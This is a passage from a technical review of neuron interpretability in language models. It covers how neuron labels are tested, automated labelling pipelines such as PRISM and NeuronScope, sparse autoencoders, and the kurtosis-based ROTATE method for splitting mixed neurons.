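The researchers applied both tests to 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, with these results:

| Basis of the label | Passed the activation test | Passed the steering test |
|---|---|---|
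| Activating examples | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Activating examples, keeping the best of several labels | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Projected token list | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Tokens most affected by steering | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three kinds of evidence given together | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| Three separate labels joined into one | 84.9% | 44.6% |

Labels based on activating examples better predicted what activates a neuron, while labels based on output tokens better predicted its effect. Combining the three labels gave nearly the best result on both, which supports recording what activates a neuron separately from the concept it promotes.

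The steering scores are much closer to chance than they look. Suppose the judge always picks the right set when a label captures the neuron's effect and guesses otherwise. A score of 45.8% then means that about 19% of the labels from token lists captured the effect, and a score of 36.9% means that only about 5% of the labels from activating examples did. The same calculation for the activation test, where chance is 50%, gives about 42% for token lists and 71% for activating examples.

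A failed steering test isn't strong evidence against a label. Each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest makes these neurons harder to steer. Neurons' scores also can't be compared with SAE features' scores. On the activation test, labels from token lists passed only 20.9% of the time for SAE features of Gemma-2-2B's MLP layers, well below 50%. An SAE feature is inactive on most texts, so it was probably often at zero for all ten sentences, and the test counts a tie as a failure.

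Researchers can also test a label by altering texts that already activate the neuron. If a neuron responds to texts that end in "press", deleting that word should lower its activation much more than deleting the first word. Geva and colleagues tried this on the 50 texts that most activated each of 1,600 WikiLM neurons. Deleting the last word generally had the larger effect, but less so in the upper layers, so labels based on the last word are less likely to be right there.

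### False positives and false negatives

The activation test shows only that a label is better than no label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which is that a neuron should fire on everything its label describes and nothing else.

A label can fail in two ways. It produces a false positive when it predicts that the neuron will fire and the neuron doesn't, and a false negative when the neuron fires on something the label doesn't cover. Huang and colleagues measure these errors with

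$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that fit the label}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the label and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that activate the neuron}}$$

Researchers looked for false positives by having a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. They looked for false negatives by searching a large corpus for passages on which the neuron fired and having the language model judge whether each fitted the label.

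They applied this to 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, using labels that GPT-4 had written for an earlier OpenAI project and that scored in the top 0.6% there. On average, about a third of the texts that fitted a label didn't activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and half of the texts that activated it didn't fit the label (recall 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and one about the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about Thursday.

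Some of these errors may involve activations too weak to matter much in the model. The researchers counted any activation above zero as firing, so if a neuron responds strongly to one concept and very weakly to many other texts, a label naming only that concept would have low recall. The Thursday example is harder to explain this way, since the label clearly covers it.

The original project had given these labels scores of at least 0.8 out of 1. GPT-4 had used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Huang and colleagues show why this can mislead. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the test can reveal the error only if one of the five random passages contains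 "2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%.

Combining neurons did little to support the labels. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the 16 neurons in a layer whose labels were most similar to the label being tested. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.73, compared with 0.69 when they used 16 random neurons from the same layer.

### Does the model use the neuron as the label suggests?

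A neuron can reliably fire on a concept even if the model doesn't rely on that neuron. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) gives two rankings of units in attention heads, one by how much their activations reveal about the type of text and the other by how much removing them lowers the probability of the right answer. The rankings can disagree because a unit can carry information that later layers never use.

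Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which are activation patching applied to neurons, to test whether a model uses a neuron for the concept in its label. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers replace the activation of a neuron labelled "years" on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

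They ran similar experiments on converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tense and naming capitals. Changing the neurons whose labels matched the task had about the same effect as changing random neurons, except in the tasks with numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Selecting neurons by how closely their activations followed the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, changing the best 20% of neurons chosen this way produced 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. The poor results were therefore due at least partly to the labels rather than the neurons.

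Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as expected, but the newer paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports one. It describes a neuron labelled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 while the model worked out the capital of the state that contains a given city. In most examples, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas". But they chose the neuron because it already seemed important in this task, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary neuron's label would pass such a test.

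*ADAG* (2026) tests automatically labelled groups of neurons in the same way. In one example, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Removing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed on their own.

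### Ablation and steering answer different questions

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that ablation suggests whether a feature is necessary for some behaviour on a given set of texts, and steering suggests whether it is sufficient in a given context. Both can push the model into states that ordinary text would never produce, so researchers need to check the effects on many prompts and against controls.

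*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) has a particularly good control. It tests neurons that seem to make a transformer fill in a particular cell of a Sudoku-type puzzle. The researchers chose 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit, then set the neurons for one of those cells to their average activation. The logit of the correct digit for that cell fell by 11.4, while the logit of the correct digit for the other cell rose by only 0.66. If this ablation had damaged the model generally, both logits should have fallen.

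The equivalent test for neuron 6 would compare passages in which the next word is "coming" with similar passages in which it is "leaving". If ablating the neuron lowers the probability of the correct next word equally in both, the result doesn't support the label "the word *coming*".

A label may still be right when an ablation has no effect. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that other units may carry the same information, in which case removing one unit understates its role. The paper therefore steers features in both directions instead of ablating them, although it acknowledges that the steering strength it uses is a convention.

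Removing neurons together can expose this kind of backup. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures the effect Δ of changing every possible subset of 12 neurons, 4,096 in all, and defines the interaction between two neurons as

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\})$$

Suppose that removing either of two neurons lowers the logit of "boat" by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 3. The interaction is 2.8, the drop beyond the sum of their separate effects. Testing either neuron alone would make it seem almost irrelevant to boats. For this reason, the study includes six neurons with weaker measured effects. All 12 neurons are chosen on one prompt before being tested on others.

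### When a label covers one meaning of several

A label that is true but incomplete can pass most of these tests. For example, a neuron might respond to and promote both boats and anger, and of 100 sampled texts on which it fires, 60 might be about boats and 40 about anger.

The label "boats" should pass the activation test, because sentences about boats activate the neuron and unrelated sentences usually don't. If 1% of unrelated sentences involved anger, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of the five did, and the boat sentences would probably still have the higher average. "Anger" should pass too, and "boats, anger and gardening" could, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues told the language model that its sentences needn't cover every group a label names. Passing is therefore no evidence that a label is complete or that every part of it is right.

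Recall is more informative here. If the neuron fires on every text about boats, the label "boats" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. Its F1 score is 0.75, well above the 0.56 that GPT-4's labels averaged, so a researcher who looked only at F1 might accept it. The low recall shows that the label is incomplete, and the researcher can read the 40 unexplained texts to find what it leaves out.

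Even then, the sample has to include weaker activations, or "boats" could have a perfect recall simply because boats activate the neuron more strongly.

*FADE* (2025) argues that any single score can mislead, so it combines four. Clarity measures whether texts written from the label activate the neuron more than random texts do. Responsiveness and purity compare the label with existing texts, and faithfulness compares it with what the model writes under steering. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) measures purity with average precision, which ranks texts from highest to lowest activation. At each text that fits the label, it calculates the fraction of texts up to and including that one that fit, then averages these fractions.

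| Texts in order of activation | Calculation for "boats" | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| boat, anger, boat, anger, boat, anger | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 | 0.76 |
| boat, boat, boat, anger, anger, anger | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 3 | 1.00 |

Average precision therefore reveals a second meaning that is about as strong as the first, but not one that is consistently weaker.

The steering test can accept a label that describes only some of the texts. If six of the 12 texts are about boats and six about anger, the judge will probably still pick that set for "boats", since the other two sets come from random neurons. Asking the judge how many of the 12 texts fit the label, or asking for the texts' themes before showing the label, would reveal more. For a gated neuron, researchers should read the texts from positive and negative steering separately, because each direction may promote a different concept.

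Ablation has the same limitation if researchers test only the behaviour named in the label. Removing the neuron might make the model worse at predicting text about boats, which would support the label "boats" whether or not the neuron also matters for anger. Testing text about anger would settle that, but researchers would only think to do so if they already suspected the second meaning. The best places to look for other possible meanings are the activating texts that the label doesn't explain and the projected token list.

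A researcher can repeat this search. After testing "boats", they set aside the texts it explains, look for a pattern in the rest, such as "anger", and test that the same way. They can stop when the remaining texts have no more in common than randomly chosen texts do.

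## How do automated systems describe a neuron with several meanings?

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to find a neuron's meanings. Early systems produced one label per neuron, while newer ones produce several, though the number depends heavily on their settings.

### The first pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. This is the OpenAI project whose best labels Huang and colleagues later tested. It had three steps:

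1. The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token.
2. GPT-4 read the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations, with a number next to each token, and wrote a short label.
3. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, saw only the label and some new text. It predicted the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.

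The average score, which is the correlation between predicted and real activations, was only about 0.15. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the project, reports that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no single concept or that GPT-4 missed it. One experiment suggests that the neurons often had no single concept. According to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the researchers started from random directions in a layer and adjusted them to be easier to describe. In layer 10, these directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because the researchers had optimised them for this score.

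The format of the prompt mattered less when GPT-4 wrote the labels than when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) replaced the activation values in the prompt with plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens (*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). The average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 but hardly changed with GPT-4 (0.121 and 0.124).

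Five of the researchers also rated GPT-4's labels without knowing which prompt had produced them. Their ratings averaged about 4.4 out of 5, although labels for neurons chosen by the same rule scored only about 0.23 in simulation. Using a weaker model than GPT-4 as the simulator probably lowered that score. Still, the raters judged each label against a display of the neuron's activations, and a label can seem to fit those examples but predict other activations poorly.

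### Choosing among many candidates

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used the same three steps but generated many candidate labels for each neuron and kept the best. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave each neuron one label for its most positive activations and another for its most negative ones, because these neurons are gated.

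A version of GPT-4o-mini, trained on successful labels, wrote 25 candidates per label from different samples of 10 to 20 activating texts. A small simulator, itself a fine-tuned copy of Llama, then scored each candidate on 20 new texts with high activations and five random ones. The candidates can differ enormously, as these five for neuron 8883 in the last layer show:

| Candidate label | Score |
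|---|---|
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, such as "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |

The neuron's activating texts include "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" ("established") and the Russian "наборов" ("of sets"). All of them contain the letters a and b in sequence, in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, but they aren't translations of each other. A system that wrote only one label could easily have stopped at "stability", which describes a meaning rather than the spelling pattern these texts share.

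Choi and colleagues compared their automated labels with those of a co-author, the best of four human annotators. On 100 random neurons, the automated labels averaged a score of 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. With a different simulator that had no special training, the scores were 0.38 and 0.34. The comparison somewhat favours the automated system, which tried 25 labels per neuron while the annotator tried about three. The full automated run cost about $21,000, or under five cents per neuron.

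### Why a single label misses meanings

The label can miss a neuron's weaker meaning because the labeller reads only texts with high activations, and these may not include that meaning. The incomplete label can then still score well.

Suppose that each of the 20 high-activation texts has one token on which the neuron fires, 14 of them about boats and six about anger, and that the neuron is silent everywhere else. The simulator predicts full activation for anything the label names. If all activations are equally strong, the correlation is close to

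$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

because silent tokens vastly outnumber active ones. "Boats" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, so it scores about 0.84. The other column gives the scores if boats produce an activation of 10 and anger only 4:

| Label | Equal activations | Anger weaker |
|---|---|---|
| "Boats" | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| "Anger" | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| "Boats and anger" | 1.00 | 0.95 |
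| "Danger and strong feeling" | 1.00 | 0.95 |

When anger activates the neuron less strongly than boats do, the label "boats" scores higher than the label that names both, because the simulator uses the longer label to predict equally strong activations for anger and boats. Generating more candidate labels wouldn't help, since the system would still select "boats".

The umbrella label in the bottom row gets the same scores as "boats and anger" unless one of the five random texts involves danger or strong feeling. It might wrongly cover fires, exams and football finals, but the test would seldom reveal this. Bills and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's labels were too broad.

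Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, identify two more ways in which scoring can hide a meaning. First, suppose a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens, and its label is tested only on randomly chosen texts. The sample will probably contain neither, so the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score for predicting that the feature never fires. Second, if activations are divided by the neuron's maximum before being put on a scale from 0 to 10, one extreme activation can reduce all the activations for a weaker meaning to zero.

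In the researchers' own ranking test, the judge sees three texts, with low, medium and high activation, and must put them in order. For 80 artificial features, they compared the correct label with one that reversed the medium and high activations. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features in the ranking test, for 67 on the 0-to-10 scale, and for at most 22 in yes-or-no tests.

Image-recognition researchers had already tried labels with several parts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes one method that produces labels such as "cat OR dog" and another that adds weights, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The weighted form would solve the problem in the table, because it predicts a weaker activation for the weaker meaning. But it needs a list of candidate concepts, while a language model can label a pattern that nobody listed in advance.

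### PRISM clusters the texts

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, group the texts that most strongly activate a neuron before writing any labels. They average the neuron's activation over each excerpt of up to 512 tokens from an English web corpus, keep the top 1% of excerpts, and sample 1,000 of them, spread evenly over that range.

An embedding model turns each of the 1,000 excerpts into a vector, so that similar excerpts have similar vectors. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes one label for each group, so every neuron gets five labels. It bases each label on the group's 20 excerpts with the highest average activation, in which square brackets mark the most active tokens.

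PRISM's polysemanticity score measures how similar the five labels are to one another:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here e is the embedding of a label, and the sum covers all ten pairs. A low value suggests that the neuron has several meanings rather than one.

The description score tests each label separately. Gemini writes ten texts for a label, and the researchers compare the neuron's average activation on them with its average activation on 1,000 random texts. If every Gemini text is paired with every random text, the AUC is the proportion of pairs in which the Gemini text has the higher activation. A meaningless label would score about 0.5. The table compares PRISM with single labels from Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the other models. The comparison used about 60 neurons or SAE features per model.

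| Units described | Single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the score of the best of five labels, but picking the best of five raises the score even when the labels are meaningless. With only ten texts per label, the best of five meaningless labels would average about 0.61. The researchers' own data include a better control. When they wrote labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons from excerpts in the lowest quarter of activations, the best of five still averaged 0.69. The 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is clearly higher than that, but the 0.71 for Llama is only slightly higher.

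The average score matters more for counting meanings, because if a neuron had five meanings, texts about each should activate it. In Llama, the average label scored barely better than chance, so many of the five labels probably don't describe anything the neuron responds to. The five labels for a Llama neuron were also often nearly as different from one another as labels from five random neurons. Kopf and colleagues read this as a sign of diverse concepts, but given the low description scores, noise in the labels is at least as likely an explanation.

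In a very small human evaluation, one co-author labelled the clusters of six neurons or features without seeing Gemini's labels, and rated how varied the meanings of each neuron or feature seemed. The ratings correlated strongly with PRISM's scores. For one neuron, both sets of labels described nearly every cluster as being about measuring time. For another, both sets included special occasions and US presidents, but encryption appeared only in the co-author's labels and personal memories only in Gemini's.

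PRISM takes about nine minutes per neuron on one graphics processor, slightly longer than the annotators in Geva and colleagues' 2022 study took per list.

### NeuronScope clusters the descriptions

In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o reads the texts that activate the neuron most strongly and writes long descriptions that include every plausible pattern. Given a second prompt, it splits these into single conditions, each a full sentence such as "This neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". An embedding model and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN group similar conditions, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes a provisional label.

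A simulator then scores the label against the neuron's real activations. GPT-4o receives the earlier versions of the label with their scores and writes eight new candidates. The best candidate goes into the next round, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

Liu and colleagues applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers in three models:

| Model | Labels per neuron | Score before feedback | Score after feedback |
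|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

Feedback raised the score in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. Some of this gain may come from selecting labels by the same score that the researchers report. When Choi and colleagues checked their selected labels on fresh texts, the scores differed by 0.04 on average. The main comparison is only between NeuronScope with and without feedback, so it shows that feedback helps, but not that several labels describe a neuron better than one. There was no human evaluation. Frequently active neurons may also have more meanings than most, so the counts may not be typical.

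The paper shows NeuronScope's labels for five Llama neurons next to a single description of each made with Choi and colleagues' method. One of the neurons, in layer 5, responds to names such as Corvallis, Fort Collins, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. NeuronScope gives it three labels: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any populated place in the world. But these are the same idea at three levels of breadth. The single description mentions US cities and universities, and "US college towns" would fit every name it lists.

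In another example, NeuronScope splits one theme across several labels and drops another. GPT-4o's first descriptions of neuron 8893 in layer 5 mention words such as "calculate" and "compute", the start of comments in program code, and faulty code. The final six labels are all about code, and three of them mention the symbol "#" or the beginning of a comment. None mentions calculation, the theme most likely to be a separate meaning. Six labels can therefore all describe one broad concept and still miss other meanings.

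### What the clustering decides

PRISM makes five clusters for every neuron. If a neuron responds only to boats, k-means still divides its texts, perhaps into ferries, sailing, fishing, naval ships and harbours. The similarity score should then show that the labels are related, but no natural cut-off separates one meaning from several. When Kopf and colleagues used more clusters, the best label improved but the average label got worse, because the extra clusters split coherent patterns. *SPICE*, which presents a method for image-recognition models, criticises earlier approaches for fixing the number of clusters by hand.

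HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters automatically, but its settings affect the result. In NeuronScope, two similar conditions are enough to form a cluster, so a wordier first description can produce more "meanings" for the same neuron.

Which texts count as similar depends on the embedding model. Suppose a neuron fires on texts about boats and texts about anger, in both English and Spanish. Suppose also that each text's vector is 0.8 times a unit vector for its topic plus 0.6 times a unit vector for its language, and that all these unit vectors are perpendicular. The squared distance between two boat texts in different languages is then 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, while the squared distance between an English boat text and an English anger text is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. With two clusters, k-means separates boats from anger. If the weights are swapped, it separates English from Spanish. Both clusters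 then contain boats and anger, so the labeller writes much the same label for each, and the neuron appears to have one meaning by PRISM's similarity score.

If a neuron responds to one concept in several languages, clustering by language could cause the opposite error, splitting "dog", "perro" and "Hund" into three meanings. PRISM's experiments used English text, so there were no translations to find or split.

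Neurons that respond to a word in any of its senses cause a different problem. PRISM embeds whole excerpts, so a neuron for the word "bank" would probably have one cluster about finance and another about rivers. PRISM also prompts Gemini to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts, which makes labels like "the word *bank*" or "word fragments such as *ab*" nearly impossible. PRISM would count such a neuron as polysemantic even though one spelling explains all its activations.

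Spelling variants are less of a problem when the system clusters by topic, because "coming" and "Coming" occur in similar texts. They matter more when the neuron is about spelling itself. NeuronScope divides neuron 2941 in layer 5 of Llama into three clusters:

- common words with altered spelling, such as extra characters, accents or odd capitals
- irregular strings with no recognisable base word
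- unusual runs of vowels or consonants

Liu and colleagues present these clusters as three distinct activation patterns. An annotator could just as reasonably label the neuron "unusual spelling" and treat the clusters as examples of it.

Researchers can't tell whether two labels should be separate just by comparing their wording, but they can test the neuron on texts that fit only one label. For the college-town neuron, they could use sentences about towns without a university. If it doesn't fire on those, they should drop the label "any populated place". For the neuron that may represent the word "bank", they could use sentences about loans and sentences about rivers that don't contain the word. If neither kind activates it, the two clusters are one meaning.

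### A label that is still looking for an answer

On Neuronpedia, a public website with automated labels for neurons and SAE features, one feature has a mixed list of highest-scoring output tokens: "aram", "ekeeping", "assicur", "afirmar", "ixen", "évalu", "さまざ", "distinta", "कई" and "spotless". Where the label should be, the page has the labeller's notes, which repeat the input several times, propose "specific linguistic structures or specific naming conventions", start again and break off mid-sentence.

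The notes describe the tokens as coming from various languages, and some as looking technical or descriptive, but don't translate them. Six of the tokens form two loose groups, though the words within each group aren't clear translations of one another. Three have related meanings. The Japanese "さまざ" begins the word for "various", the Hindi "कई" means "several", and "distinta" is Spanish or Italian for "different". The other three begin or form verbs: "assicur" (Italian, "to assure"), "afirmar" (Spanish or Portuguese, "to affirm") and "évalu" (French, "to evaluate").

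The labeller also mixed up the activating examples. It received a list of six tokens on which the feature fires and a separate list of the tokens that follow them. Matching the two lists in order gives "itt" and "in" from "melittin", "of EGF", "to study", "Q:", "Shooting" and "Pak Tong". The labeller instead paired "to" with "oting" and placed "itt" in "Acinetobacter", which doesn't contain it. In three of the six texts, the feature seems to fire on the first token. The labeller mentioned "introductory tokens", which is close to this pattern, but didn't check it.

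In another Neuronpedia entry, for unit 1950 in GPT-2 small, the label is a statement that there is not enough information to determine the behaviour of "neuron 4". This is easy to recognise as a failure. The unfinished notes are riskier, because a program that searches labels for "naming conventions" would return the feature they were written for as a match.

A person could improve on the multilingual entry in a few minutes by checking the feature's scores for the English words "various", "several" and "different". If those words also score well above average, the feature may promote the idea of variety in several languages. If they don't, "no pattern found" is a better label than either group of translations.

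## Can a mixed neuron be split into separate concepts?

A researcher can give two labels to a neuron that promotes both boats and anger, but the labels don't show which part of the neuron handles which concept. Researchers have two main ways to find out. They can train a second network on the model's activations and study that network's features instead of the neurons, or they can take apart a single neuron's weights without running any text through the model.

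### Replacing neurons with learned features

The usual choice for the second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here x is an activation vector from the model, each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and x̂ is the SAE's copy of x. The function f sets most features to zero, and each column of the decoder matrix is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

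$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

so the SAE has to copy x accurately while keeping the total activation of its features low. It often has 16 to 64 times as many features as x has entries.

The penalty on total activation pushes the SAE toward separating concepts. Suppose neuron A fires on boats and anger, neuron B fires on boats and Korean text, and a text about boats gives both an activation of 1. Two features that each copy one neuron would have a total activation of 2. A single feature in the direction (1, 1)/√2 produces the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the SAE gets a smaller penalty if it learns a feature for boats.

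The SAE describes the layer in terms of other units, called features, rather than splitting neuron A. To find out what neuron A does, researchers still have to work out which features overlap with its weights.

SAE features are often easier to describe than neurons. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared 100 random features from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each and used it to predict activations on new text. The features were significantly more interpretable on average. The neurons that the researchers inspected by hand typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

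However, a feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four SAE designs they tested found only 7% to 9% of the directions, even though their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%. The SAEs mainly found the most common directions. Rare concepts are the most likely to share neurons, at least in the toy networks, so an SAE may miss many of the concepts that make neurons mixed.

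Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding either the feature directions or the patterns that trigger the features at or near random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In a test of targeted edits to the model, they scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. As with the random directions in BERT, a clear label is weak evidence that an SAE has found a separate concept in the model.

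### Searching a token list for topics

An early attempt to separate concepts using only the weights worked directly on token lists. Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, took several hundred words from the ends of a GPT-2 neuron's projected token list and looked for groups of ten that tend to occur together in Wikipedia. They scored each pair of words with

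$$\mathrm{npmi}(a,b) = \frac{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

This score is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always occur together. If two words each occur in 1% of passages and occur together in 0.1%, their score is 0.33.

One list contained topics about finance, places and sport. In the largest GPT-2, the top end of an MLP neuron's list had an average of 9.1 topics with a coherence score of 0.117, compared with 5.8 topics and a score of 0.064 for random sets of tokens. The neurons' topics were more coherent, but a search through several hundred words will find related groups even if the words are random, so the number of topics isn't a count of the neuron's concepts.

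### Why a peaked distribution suggests one concept

ROTATE, the method Avrahamy and colleagues used to separate "ride" from "gl" in a Gemma neuron, looks for new directions instead of groups of words. It starts from the distribution of a weight vector's scores over the whole vocabulary and measures how peaked that distribution is by its kurtosis:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

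Here μ is the average score and σ the standard deviation. Subtracting 3 gives a normal distribution a kurtosis of zero.

Suppose a vocabulary has ten tokens, and a neuron gives one of them a score of 10 and the others 0. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 3, so the high token is 3 standard deviations above average and each of the others is a third of a standard deviation below it. The kurtosis is 0.1 × 3⁴ + 0.9 × (1/3)⁴ − 3, or about 5.1. If the neuron instead gives five tokens a score of 10 and the other five 0, every token is exactly one standard deviation from the average, and the kurtosis is −2.

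A narrow concept matches a few dozen tokens out of many thousands, so a vector for that concept alone should have high kurtosis. Mixing concepts lowers the kurtosis, because sums of independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution. If n concepts have independent scores with the same kurtosis K and a neuron combines them equally, the mixture has kurtosis K/n. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore look for directions near the neuron's vector with higher kurtosis.

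As evidence for this idea, they computed the kurtosis of the concept vectors that Hong and colleagues had selected in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and 95% in OLMo. This evidence is partly circular because Hong and colleagues chose those vectors for their clear token lists. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, so high kurtosis is at least learned.

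Kurtosis measures how few tokens a vector strongly affects, which isn't quite the same as whether the vector has one meaning. A vector that points at a single glitch token has very high kurtosis. GPT-2's partition neuron, which separates tokens by their leading space, has one clear function but could have very low kurtosis because that function involves the whole vocabulary.

### How ROTATE searches

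ROTATE turns the neuron's weight vector w into a new vector v of the same length and scores it with the loss

$$L = -\lambda \log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A higher kurtosis lowers the loss, and moving away from w raises it. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. To produce v, the method multiplies w by the matrix

$$R = I - 2\,\frac{h h^{T}}{\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

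where h is an adjustable vector. This is a reflection in the plane at right angles to h, although the researchers call it a rotation. For example, if w is (1, 0) and h is (1, −1), then v is (0, 1). A single reflection can turn w into any vector of the same length, by setting h to w − v. The matrix therefore fixes only the length of v, and the cosine term is all that keeps v near w. It also explains why using two reflections, which make a true rotation, gave almost identical results.

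The search runs in rounds:

1. ROTATE chooses a random h and adjusts it in up to 3,000 small steps to lower the loss.
2. It saves the resulting v, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel.
3. It masks the tokens whose scores in that channel are far from the average, so that they no longer count towards the kurtosis. In the best settings, the threshold was 4 standard deviations.
4. It starts again from w, and stops after 50 channels.

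Masking is essential because without it, 20 rounds kept finding nearly the same direction and together accounted for only 19% of the neuron's length, compared with 78% with masking. The more common approach in statistics, subtracting each channel from w before the next round, also worked less well than masking. The number 50 was fixed in advance and is not an estimate of how many concepts a neuron has.

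### Neuron 9005

The paper's main example is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. It is a gated neuron whose gate is mostly positive, so the linear part determines the sign of its activation. The researchers ran ROTATE separately on the gate vector, the linear input vector and the output vector.

| | Positive activation | Negative activation |
|---|---|---|
| Typical texts | Code with comparisons, text about plus and minus signs | "It wasn't until 1817", "for many years" |
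| Gate channel | "negative, Negative" | "until, Until" |
| Linear input channel | "negative, positive", which matches the text | "until, Until", which points the opposite way |
| Activation in the example | +2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens promoted | "negative, positive", dashes, symbols that close a piece of code | "wasn't, weren't, didn't", "until, Till, hasta, jusqu", "wait, waiting, waited" |

To find out which sign of the activation promotes which tokens, the researchers use skewness, the average of the third power of the same standardised scores. In the ten-token example above, the skewness is about 2.7. If the one unusual token had a score of −10, the skewness would be −2.7 and the kurtosis would stay the same. The neuron's "until" output channel has a skewness of −4.2, so its meaningful tokens are at the bottom end, where a negative activation promotes them.

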